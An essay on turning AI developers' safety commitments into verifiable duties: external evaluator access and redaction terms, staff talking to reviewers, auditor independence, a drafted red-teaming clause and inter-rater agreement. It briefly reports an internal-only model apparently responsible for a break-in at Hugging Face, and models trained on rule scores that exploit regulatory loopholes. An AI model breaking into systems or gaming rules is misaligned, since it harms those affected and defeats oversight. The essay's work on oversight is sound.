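METR worked for readers under very different terms in the space of ten weeks, although the company and the reviewer were the same.

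| METR's publication in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, on the model Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mainly information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview, plus ten business days of model access | Could review and edit METR's draft, after which METR signed off on it |
| October 20, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
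| November 5, on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR (2026) did the September evaluation without pay and disclosed the editing arrangement at the top of the summary. Anthropic's formal power was strongest in October, when it had a veto, but the published review still criticizes the company sharply. After hearing from Anthropic, METR made only minor changes and altered none of its conclusions. In November Anthropic had a narrower right, which it used to redact heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's reason, that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

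More access probably explains much of the difference, because a reviewer who sees more secrets has more to leave out. The public sees only the reviews that companies chose not to veto, so we can't conclude from October that vetoes are harmless.

The November terms included a good safeguard by allowing METR to state that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot check the reasoning, but they know where information is missing from it.

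Anthropic will have no veto over its embedded evaluators, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish, so a drafter who borrowed the phrase "independent evaluator" from Anthropic's announcement would have to specify which kind.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay may be harmless or even necessary, for instance while engineers repair a flaw that attackers could use. But a report on whether a model is safe to release loses most of its value if it appears after the release. A duty that allows delays should therefore limit their length and bar the developer from releasing the model during a delay.

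The two assessors that have described their OpenAI terms in detail accepted different restrictions. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In its social media announcement, Apollo said that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. That limit on redactions is worth having but hard to enforce, because unfavorable findings about a model usually rest on confidential information.

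Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has editorial control of its report but may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A model of this kind was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version before release could not have caught that incident, because the danger arose earlier in development. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, so it could discover a similar danger in time. It could report the danger to OpenAI and the board's committee, but not to the public.

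### Whether staff may talk to the reviewer

Documents rarely show everything a reviewer needs. An engineer may know that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, or that the team ran a test three times and reported only the best result. External review therefore depends partly on whether staff feel free to tell reviewers such things.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job.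 In a letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. Talking to METR could have been part of Korbak's work, and he could still have shared something in a way that a policy forbade. The dispute shows that employees are exposed when an external review has no rule on conversations, because they have to guess what they may tell the reviewer and their employer decides afterward whether they guessed right.

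Existing protections mostly cover disclosures to people other than external evaluators. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith through the channels the policy describes. OpenAI's public summary of the policy affirms their right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office, but METR is not a government agency. SB 53 forbids large developers to punish safety staff for reporting certain dangers, but it covers only reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act on them. None of these protections clearly covers an engineer who answers an evaluator's question.

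The new pilots cover conversations with employees, but on terms that favor the company. Apollo may not publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

OpenAI has a fair reason to want this, because an employee may be mistaken or may pass on gossip, and a published report would give the error authority. An attestation also gives the reviewer a statement the company is accountable for. But it means management learns what somebody told the reviewer, and in a small team it may be obvious who. An engineer who followed the news of the October dismissals might well say nothing. The simplest remedy is to let the reviewer interview staff without a manager present, to have it submit claims for confirmation without naming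 anyone, and to state in the duty itself that answering a reviewer's questions is authorized work.

### What happened when pollution auditors stopped depending on their clients

Even with full access and willing witnesses, a reviewer may report what the client wants. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, in the 2013 paper *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan.

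Gujarat required certain industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. The limits were numerical, such as 150 milligrams per cubic meter for particles in chimney gas, so auditors didn't have to decide what "adequate" meant. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

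The researchers worked with the regulator for two years, in 2009 and 2010, and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring auditors as before. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

- The regulator's scheme assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, whatever they reported.
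- Engineers from independent technical colleges returned to a random sample of plants, soon after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The engineers also took measurements at control plants, so the researchers could check auditors' readings under the old system. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. In response, the plants they audited cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

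Some auditors worked for plants in both groups during the same period and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the change. However, because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, the experiment cannot show whether random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements accounted for most of the improvement.

This finding is worrying for AI safety duties because the obligation in Gujarat had everything that makes one verifiable, including an exact threshold and a standard way of measuring it, and the reports were still mostly wrong about the plants that broke the law. The first DSA auditors left the law's interpretation to the company, but they could at least say that the law was vague. From 2028, Illinois will have each developer hire its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

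The AI evaluators have removed one source of pressure by declining payment. Transluce takes none for its pilot, and METR's September evaluation was also unpaid. But an evaluator can still lose access, which creates similar pressure for an organization whose reputation rests on seeing what others cannot. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR lacks the staff for the task. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of them. He argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to step aside.

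Anthropic has likened its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for the state and a bank cannot dismiss them. Still, METR's published criticism of Anthropic is far blunter than anything the Gujarat auditors wrote about their clients, so dependence has evidently not silenced it. Nobody has yet rechecked AI evaluators' work, as the engineers' repeat visits did for the Gujarat audits, to find out whether the evaluators miss or soften anything.

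### Four levels of assurance, and the case for flexibility

Readers of a review also need to know how much confidence it deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Speak mainly to the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
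| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale would let a drafter replace "external review" with "an AAL-2 audit". It would also have made some of the autumn's publications easier to compare. METR's October review, which used only the company's own report, offers at most the assurance described in the first row, while an embedded team that can check for itself could approach the second. Neither could rule out that a company was deliberately hiding something.

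The boundaries are imprecise because "less reliance" on a company's statements is a matter of degree. Several of the people who worked on the proposal belong to METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from wider demand for audits. However, the proposal calls for auditors to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry, and for standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor. It also calls for a nonprofit body, with standards approved by government, that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

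Industry prefers looser terms, and the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, argues for them in a report on third-party assessment. The Forum gives three reasons to bring in outsiders: to confirm the developer's tests, to test the model by different methods, or to supply expertise the developer lacks. Checking a few of the developer's results may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, but a model close to one may also need new tests by people with their own methods.

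The Forum adds that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that without technical standards their results are hard to compare. Repeating a developer's tests takes time and computing power and may reveal trade secrets. Even careful work may not reproduce the original numbers, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Requiring a full outside review of every model could tie up the few good assessors on models that hardly need them.

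Ajeya Cotra also doubts that strict auditing is possible yet, but for different reasons. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The terms "verifying" and "auditing" therefore imply more rigor than the science currently supports.

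These are good arguments for leaving the method and depth of a review open, but not for letting the developer decide whether a review takes place. The phrase "where appropriate" in the example clause allows the developer to decide that, and the Forum's report uses the same phrase about its members' practices. If assessors are scarce, they can review fewer models, as long as somebody other than the developer's release team picks the models or the rule for picking them is fixed in advance. Cotra's objection affects how reviewers should report their findings. If nobody can yet measure the risk, a reviewer should have to publish reasons and evidence, because a bare "pass" would imply more than anybody knows.

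### Rewriting the external-review half of the clause

The rewritten red-teaming clause already obliges the developer to keep a plan, a log and the results. A companion clause on external review could read as follows, again with illustrative numbers:

> 1. An outside reviewer must examine the red-teaming of each model before the developer deploys it. The developer must draw the reviewer by lot from a published list of at least three organizations that hold no equity in the developer and receive less than 5% of their income from it.
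> 2. The developer must pay a fixed fee to an independent trustee before the review begins. The trustee must pay the reviewer when it delivers its report, whatever the report concludes.
> 3. At least 20 working days before deployment, the developer must give the reviewer the plan, the complete log, the results and access to the exact version it will deploy, with safeguards on and off.
> 4. The reviewer must rescore every logged attempt. It may question any employee who worked on the tests, without a manager present. Answering its questions is authorized work, and the developer must not penalize anyone for it.
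> 5. The reviewer must answer two questions separately and give reasons: did the developer follow the red-teaming clause, and was the testing enough to support releasing the model?
> 6. The developer must publish the report by the day of deployment. It may remove only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. It must not change the two answers. The reviewer may state what kind of evidence is missing and whether the answers depend on it.
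> 7. If the first answer is no, the developer must not deploy the model until the reviewer confirms that the developer has fixed the fault. If the second answer is no, the board must decide whether to deploy and must publish its reasons beforehand.
> 8. Each year, a second organization from the list must repeat one in five reviews, chosen at random, and publish any differences.

Rule 4 requires every attempt because a sample would be too weak a check. If the developer had recorded one success as a failure in a log of 300 attempts, a reviewer who checked 30 at random would miss it nine times out of ten.

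Rule 7 deliberately treats the answers differently. Competent reviewers may disagree about whether the testing was enough, and letting a private organization that is accountable to nobody block a release based on its own judgment would be a large step. The board can overrule the reviewer, but it must do so publicly and under its own name.

The list in Rule 1 is the weakest part, because the developer writes it and could fill it with three organizations that have never criticized anyone. A list kept by a regulator could be better, and California's new registry of AI auditors might eventually serve as one. Until then, an auditor can at least check how the developer chose the organizations and whether it left out any that had applied.

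Under this clause, the manager's memo in the March example would have had no effect, because the developer could not have waived the review. The developer would also have had to delay the release. The testers finished their report on March 3, so a reviewer who received everything that day would have had until March 31, three weeks after the model went out.

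## Turning a commitment into checks and testing the wording on readers

A reviewer checking whether a developer followed its policy needs questions that can be answered from the evidence. Few safety frameworks include such questions, so someone has to derive them from the text first. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess a framework, which differ greatly in how much they leave to the reviewer's judgment.

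### Grades, controls and maturity levels

Grading the text as it stands takes the least work. The reviewer marks each commitment as pass or fail, or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Outsiders can easily match the grades to the framework, but a grade for "adequate red-teaming" still depends on what the reviewer considers adequate.

A company can instead translate its framework into controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that modify a risk. It states an objective for each commitment and lists the controls that should achieve it. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls and answers yes or no for each. Homewood and colleagues illustrate this with the invented objective of keeping a safety case accurate after the company deploys a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The left column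 lists their five controls, and the right column shows how each could pass without achieving the objective.

| Control | How the answer could be yes while the safety case is wrong |
|---|---|
| Two team members are the designated safety-case monitors | Both have other full-time work and never open the document |
| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | Nobody recognizes a new attack as an incident |
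| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | Attackers do not send feedback |
| The company reviews its threat model every quarter | The attack appears a week after the review |
| Staff hold a safety-case meeting after each release | The meeting lasts five minutes |

Suppose the safety case claims that the model will not help anyone make a nerve agent, and two weeks after release somebody publishes a jailbreak that gets it to do so. All five answers could still be yes, because no control requires anybody to correct the safety case when new facts contradict it. A better control would be "Within five working days of learning of a successful jailbreak, a safety-case monitor shall retest every claim it affects and correct any that fails." The company would still miss jailbreaks that nobody reports, so the reviewer should also pick a few claims from the safety case and test whether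 they are still true.

The remaining option is a process maturity framework, which grades how well a company runs a process on a five-level scale. Homewood and colleagues apply it to a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At level 1, the company does little or no forecasting. At level 3, it consistently follows a fully described process and uses the forecasts in management decisions. At level 5, its forecasts are as accurate as those of the best forecasters, and the reviewer can recalculate the scores. Companies often aim for level 3, but in this example they do not have to track the accuracy of their forecasts until level 4, so a company could reach level 3 with a well-run process whose forecasts were always wrong.

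Homewood and colleagues suggest grading the text for a minimal review and using controls for more ambitious ones. None of their suggested packages uses maturity levels. Whichever approach a company chooses, it writes the checks itself or hires a firm to write them, so it can decide what "adequate" means after making the promise, much as Meta defined "timely" for its auditor. A drafter can prevent this by writing the checks into the duty.

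### Writing the checks into the duty

Requirements engineers have a routine for this:

1. Split the clause into single duties and number them.
2. Give each duty a fit criterion (a measurement and threshold).
3. Name the method an auditor will use to verify it.
4. Name the record that will serve as evidence.
5. State the purpose that the duty serves.

Splitting a commitment into separate checks matters because a developer can meet some of the requirements in a sentence and miss others. The rewritten red-teaming clause says in one sentence how many specialists are needed, how experienced they must be and how long they must work. If one specialist has four years' experience instead of the required five, an auditor with a single box to tick must either overlook the breach or fail the whole exercise.

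Robertson and Robertson (2003), in *Volere Requirements Specification Template*, use the fit criterion to test the requirement itself. They argue that if the writer cannot find one, the requirement is ambiguous or nobody understands it well enough. O'Reilly's *Fit Criteria and Rationale* contrasts a rope "of a suitable size", which no buyer could check, with one 2 centimeters in diameter and 2 meters long. The Robertsons also make a goal measurable by defining every adjective and adverb in it. For a promise to give customers an "immediate and complete response", they define "immediate" as "during the course of a telephone call" and "complete" as giving the product's availability and price.

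For the third step, NASA distinguishes four methods of verification, all of which an AI auditor could use:

- In an inspection, the auditor examines the product or its records, for example by reading the log of attacks.
- In a demonstration, somebody shows that a thing works without collecting detailed data, for example by shutting down a model while the auditor watches.
- In a test, the auditor uses the product under controlled conditions and collects detailed data, for example by rerunning attacks from the log.
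- In an analysis, the auditor relies on calculation or modeling, for example to work out an upper bound on the attack success rate.

Applied to parts of the red-teaming clause, the five steps produce entries like these:

| Duty | Fit criterion | Method | Record | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Test the version for release | The tested and released files have the same fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file does | Inspection | Both fingerprints, with dates | The results describe the model people will use |
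| R2. Use skilled testers | Five years in the field and one year attacking AI models | Inspection | Work histories that former employers confirm | Testers find serious weaknesses |
| R3. Give full access at once | Each specialist can use every listed function on day one | Demonstration | Access log | Testers do not lose working days |
| R4. Repair flaws | 300 new attempts without a success | Test | Log of the new round | The repair works |

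Filling in the method column does not make an obligation verifiable. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2010) warned that engineers often treat the choice of a method as the only evidence that a requirement is verifiable. A drafter could write "inspection" beside "adequate red-teaming", and the auditor still would not know what to look for.

The record column needs a rule for missing records. In *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, Arief, Akarma and colleagues (2026) present software that links each requirement to its evidence and gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. By default, missing evidence makes the verdict inconclusive rather than a pass. They tested the software mainly on its own specification, so its value elsewhere is uncertain, but an auditor can adopt the rule without the software.

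### Seven readings of one sentence

The person who wrote a clause has trouble noticing that it has a second meaning. The remedy is to have other people apply the clause separately and compare what they do.

*Semi-Automated Protocol Disambiguation and Code Generation* (Yen, Lévai and colleagues, 2020) shows how much readers of the same specification can differ. It examined how 39 students in a graduate networking course had implemented the Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP) from its specification. ICMP is a simple protocol from 1981 that computers use, among other things, to check whether another machine is reachable. The researchers tested the students' programs with a standard message, and only 24 sent back a reply that Linux could read. Of the rest, one did not compile and 14 contained errors.

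Some of those errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as putting bytes in the wrong order, so the specification did not cause all of them. But students read one sentence in it seven different ways. The sentence requires a checksum calculated over the message "starting with the ICMP Type" but does not specify where to stop. Some students stopped partway through the header, and others included the whole message, used the header of a different protocol or picked a fixed length such as 8 or 36.

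Every student must have found the sentence clear enough to write code from it, so asking readers whether a clause is clear would reveal less than giving them a case to judge. The cases also have to be awkward, because a test with plain messages would not have separated two of the seven readings, which differ only when a message carries certain optional fields.

The rewritten red-teaming clause has the same defect as the checksum sentence. It requires 300 attempts without defining where an attempt ends. If a specialist holds 30 conversations and tries ten prompts in each, one auditor could count 300 attempts and another 30.

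### Measuring agreement

Legal experts also disagree about whether AI systems comply with rules. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had six people with legal training judge 120 excerpts of technical documentation against articles of the EU's AI Act. Three of the six scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

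Some of this disagreement came from differences between the experts rather than from the law's wording. One expert was generally stricter than the others and another more lenient, and leaving out both would have raised alpha to 0.786. Average disagreement was highest for Article 10, which covers data, and Article 15, which requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy. A language model wrote the excerpts, which described fictional systems, and some of the experts were still students, so experienced auditors working with real documents might agree more or less than these experts did.

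For two readers who each answer pass or fail, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa. It compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether AI models follow their developers' written rules, gives the formula:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In a hypothetical example, two auditors separately judge the same 20 cases, once under the original wording of a clause and once under a rewrite.

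| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the case | 9 | 10 |
| Both fail it | 3 | 8 |
| Only the first auditor passes it | 4 | 1 |
| Only the second auditor passes it | 4 | 1 |
| Observed agreement | 60% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 54.5% | 50.5% |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.80 |

Under the original wording, each auditor passes 13 of the 20 cases, or 65%. If they passed cases at random at that rate, both would pass a case 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% of the time and both would fail it 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% of the time, so they would agree 54.5% of the time by chance. They actually agree on 60% of cases, which is barely better and gives a kappa of (0.60 − 0.545) ÷ (1 − 0.545), or 0.12. The same calculation for the rewrite gives 0.80.

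Kappa can mislead when most of the cases deserve the same verdict. In *SpecEval*, the human raters' agreement scores looked low because most of the answers they judged complied with the rules. If our two auditors both passed 18 cases and each failed a different one of the remaining two, they would still agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be −0.05. A drafter should therefore include plenty of cases that ought to fail.

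Kappa is also unstable in small samples. *Beyond Training* (2026), which used a weighted version of kappa for seven items, found that a single changed rating could move the result by about 0.13. With our 20 cases, one more disagreement would lower the rewrite's kappa from 0.80 to 0.70. Publishing the raw counts alongside kappa is safer.

Individual disagreements between readers are more useful to a drafter than the overall agreement rate. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters judged whether 150 automated checks matched the written rules of software projects. They agreed on 94% of the verdicts. They differed on some part of their assessment for ten checks, and six of those disagreements were about the trigger, a condition that applied the check to more situations than the rule covered.

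Assessors can also disagree when records are missing. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3 and gave the same score to only 60% of them. They differed mostly where a document described a practice but no separate record showed that anyone carried it out.

Auditors can agree closely on whether a developer followed a rule even when the rule is a poor one. Two auditors would agree perfectly about a duty to red-team every model on a Tuesday, though the choice of day does nothing for safety. Arief and colleagues make the same point about their software, which checks how a requirement is worded but cannot determine whether it is the right requirement.

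### Looking for the cheapest way to comply

Readers who take part in an agreement test usually try to apply the clause fairly. A company under pressure to release a model may not, so a drafter also needs a hostile reader. This person looks for the least a company could do and still satisfy every fit criterion. If doing only that would defeat the purpose of the duty, the drafter changes the wording and the hostile reader tries again.

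According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), exploiting a loophole requires knowing one's own goals, inferring the other party's, seeing that they conflict and noticing the ambiguity. A hostile reader therefore needs to know the reason for each duty as well as its text, so the purpose column is useful here too.

Language models can do some of this reading. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) collected real regulations whose loopholes had later been closed and built 32 simulations around the uncorrected versions. They then trained a model to maximize its score under those rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. It rediscovered an average of 61% of the closed loopholes. The same model without the extra training found 54% when the researchers collected many answers from it, so a drafter could get much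 of the benefit without training a model.

The model may have encountered descriptions of some of these loopholes before the experiment, in which case a new clause would be harder for it. The results on repairs are more discouraging, because language models often wrote corrections that blocked only the most obvious exploit and left the underlying weakness in place. A drafter should therefore repeat the hostile reading after every repair.

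### What automated checkers can do

Simple checkers search for suspect phrases. Arief and colleagues tested theirs by planting defects in 36 requirements. It detected "where possible and as appropriate" all 36 times, and it detected every removal of acceptance criteria. It never detected a second "shall" clause added to a requirement, so a person or a better tool still has to split sentences into single duties.

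Language models can also consider meaning, with mixed results. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to find defects in 13 requirements for a NASA robot and compared the answers with those of three human evaluators. In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, found 33% of the defects and flagged 11% of the places where the humans saw no problem. The best model found 47% of the defects. The models almost always failed to flag unnecessary or incorrect requirements.

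A follow-up study, *MARQ* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026), found that written guidance helped. It gave three models a checklist of rules for each quality criterion and scored them by F1, which combines the share of defects found with the share of flags that were right and has a maximum of 1. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 0.55 to 0.80 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.52 to 0.62, though GPT-5.6 Sol also raised more false alarms. The checklist and the answer key came from the same experts, so the scores partly show how well a model can imitate those experts. Neither study covered verifiability, the quality that matters most to an auditor, because the background material did not give the evaluators enough information to judge it.

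People may also do worse with a model's help. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), 34 students looked for defects in two sets of requirements, once with ChatGPT and once without. They were less accurate with ChatGPT and did not save a significant amount of time. The students were beginners, and the models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old. Still, a drafter loses little by reading a clause unaided before asking a model about it.

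Models look more promising as extra readers. In the AI Act study by Marino and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. This does not make it more reliable than the lawyers, because a median reduces the effect of any one person's strictness. An older model, o3 mini, was more lenient than the experts on 54% of the excerpts, which would be a serious fault in an auditor.

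Comparing two models' verdicts can also reveal where a duty no longer settles a case. *PENUMBRA* (Rhodes, 2026) had two models judge an AI financial adviser's replies under obligations such as "do not selectively omit material information". A program edited each reply a little at a time until the verdict changed. One resulting pair of replies differed by three words, which told the client that the company had "customer concentration issues". The program produced 144 such pairs across 60 obligations. In 66 of them, the two models agreed on one reply and disagreed on the other.

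Each model had used a written checklist for the obligation, so Rhodes had them judge the 66 disputed pairs again from the obligation alone. They still disagreed on 30, which suggests that the obligation itself does not settle those cases. They now agreed on 35, which suggests that the checklist had caused those disputes. However, 37% of the disputes also disappeared when the models judged again with the checklist, so repeating the judgment may explain some of the 35 agreements. Nobody has yet compared the models' verdicts with human ones. Still, the distinction is useful for control frameworks, where a reviewer needs to know whether a problem lies in the obligation or in the checks written from it. A drafter could also give such pairs to human readers as test cases.

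Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, used language models to convert regulations directly into software test cases. In 19 financial documents, they judged 77.6% of the requirements suitable for automation. Their method rejected a rule that limited certain orders to the "Core Bond Trading Session", because the rule did not state when that session takes place. Trading rules are full of prices, quantities and times, so the share would probably be lower for a safety framework.

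### The full clause under test

The two rewritten halves of the example clause, on red-teaming and on external review, can now go through the same process. A hostile reading of them turns up several cheap ways to comply:

| What the developer could do | Repair |
|---|---|
| Delete biological weapons from its policy the day before testing | Cover every risk the policy has named since training began |
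| Use a dangerous model throughout the company and never release it | Count wide internal use as deployment |
| Log 300 one-line prompts | Define an attempt |
| Hire specialists who define success so narrowly that nothing qualifies | Have the reviewer approve the definition before testing |
| Block only the exact wording of a successful attack | Require new attempts that vary it |
| Switch off the safeguards the day after release | Require the developer to keep them on |

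Revised wording can contain new loopholes, so it needs a hostile reading too. For example, if "deployment" excluded use by everyone who tests a model, the developer could call all its engineers testers. The definition below therefore limits the exclusion to 50 named people. The numbers are again illustrative.

> In this clause, "must" marks an obligation. To "deploy" a model is to let anyone use it other than up to 50 named people who train, test or review it. If a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) change, it counts as a new model. An "attempt" is a new session in which a specialist pursues one harmful goal and sends at least five prompts, or fewer if one succeeds sooner. Rules 1 to 15 apply before every deployment.
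>
> Before testing begins:
>
> 1. The developer must draw an outside reviewer by lot from a regulator's list or, if none exists, from its own published list of at least three organizations. The reviewer must hold no equity in the developer and get less than 5% of its income from the developer.
> 2. The developer must pay a fixed fee to an independent trustee. The trustee must pay the reviewer when the reviewer delivers its report, whatever the report concludes.
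> 3. The head of model testing must appoint two specialists for each severe risk that the developer's policy has named since the model's training began. Each must have five years' experience in the field and one year's experience of attacking AI models.
> 4. The specialists must write a plan that defines a success and sets the number of attempts for each risk, with at least 300 against the active safeguards.
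> 5. The reviewer must approve the definition of a success.
>
> During testing:
>
> 6. The head of model testing must give the specialists full access from the first day to the exact version the developer will deploy, with safeguards on and off, and at least $10,000 per risk for model usage.
> 7. The specialists must each work for ten days, choose the attacks, complete the plan and repeat any attempt that a technical fault interrupts.
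> 8. The developer must keep a time-stamped log of every attempt for five years.
> 9. If an attempt succeeds against the active safeguards, the developer must fix the flaw. The specialists must then make 300 new attempts for that risk without a success, including at least 100 variations of the successful attack.
>
> After testing:
>
> 10. At least 20 working days before deployment, the developer must give the reviewer the plan, the log, the results and the same access as the specialists.
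> 11. The reviewer must rescore every attempt. It may question any employee who worked on the tests, without a manager present. Answering is authorized work, and the developer must not penalize anyone for it.
> 12. The reviewer must answer two questions separately and give reasons: did the developer follow rules 1 to 10, and was the testing enough to support deployment?
> 13. The developer must publish the reviewer's report, removing only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The developer must not change the two answers. The reviewer may state what kind of evidence is missing and whether the answers depend on it.
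> 14. If the first answer is no, the developer must not deploy the model until the reviewer confirms that the developer has fixed the fault.
> 15. If the second answer is no, the board must decide whether to deploy the model and must publish its reasons.
>
> After deployment:
>
> 16. The developer must keep the tested safeguards on. It may add others without new tests.
> 17. Each year, a second organization from the list must choose one in five reviews at random, repeat them and publish any differences.

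Several rules still group related duties to keep the text readable. In the auditor's checklist, rule 7 would become four entries, each with its own record. The workload is possible but tight. At three minutes a prompt, 300 attempts of five prompts each would take 75 hours, almost half of the 160 hours that two specialists work in ten days.

Rule 3 would not require a developer to test for a risk that its policy never named. The reviewer could object to this only in its second answer, which still requires judgment. A drafter who tests the clause on readers should therefore calculate kappa separately for the two answers, since a high score for the first could hide a low one for the second.

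The reader test itself needs awkward cases, and these four are a start:

| Case | Verdict under the full clause |
|---|---|
| The specialists hold 30 sessions for one risk and send ten prompts in each | Breach of rule 7, because they made 30 attempts of the 300 in the plan |
| Two thousand employees write code with an untested model | Breach, because this counts as deployment |
| A specialist obtains a recipe for a poison with one step missing | Depends on the definition that the reviewer approved |
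| After release, the developer updates a filter, which now lets through an attack it used to block | Unclear |

In the last case, one auditor could decide that the updated filter is still the tested safeguard, while another could decide that the developer has replaced it. Rule 16 needs one more sentence: "An updated safeguard counts as the tested one only if it still blocks every attack in the log that the original blocked." An auditor could check this by rerunning those attacks.

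## Where precise rules fail

The full clause replaces one sentence with 17 rules, and a company could satisfy all of them and still release a dangerous model. Legal scholars have long argued about when exact wording is worth its drawbacks. They call an exact instruction a rule and a broad one a standard, which here doesn't mean a technical document like ISO's. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) describes a rule as a norm that requires or forbids a particular action in particular circumstances. A standard sets a goal or value and leaves the choice of action open. For example, a speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard.

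### When a rule pays for itself

Before a drafter can write "at least 300 attempts", somebody has to find out how many attempts are enough. Writing "adequate" takes no such research, but every developer and auditor then has to work out what the word requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes the economics of this trade-off. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. A rule is therefore worth the extra cost of creating it when it will settle many similar cases.

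A simple version of the comparison needs four costs. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and let r and s be the costs of applying each of them to one case. The rule is cheaper when the number of cases, n, is large enough:

> n > (R − S) ÷ (s − r)

Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $5,000 to apply, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $50,000 to apply. The rule pays for itself after 20 cases. If it goes out of date in a year, it must be applied to 20 cases within that year to recover the extra cost of writing it.

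Kaplow's reasoning favors exact wording for routine matters such as logs, dates and access, and broad wording for rare decisions. If twelve companies each release three models a year, a rule about testing before release applies 36 times a year, and a rule about log entries applies many thousands of times. A rule about what to do after a model breaks into another company's systems might apply once, and the next break-in could look quite different.

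Rules also guide people before they act. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to conform to a rule they can easily apply to their own plans than to a standard whose content is set later. A developer can plan for 300 attempts in February but can only guess what a court will eventually consider adequate.

This analysis assumes that someone, such as a judge, will decide what the standard requires. A company that interprets its own framework avoids both the work of writing a rule and interpretation by a judge.

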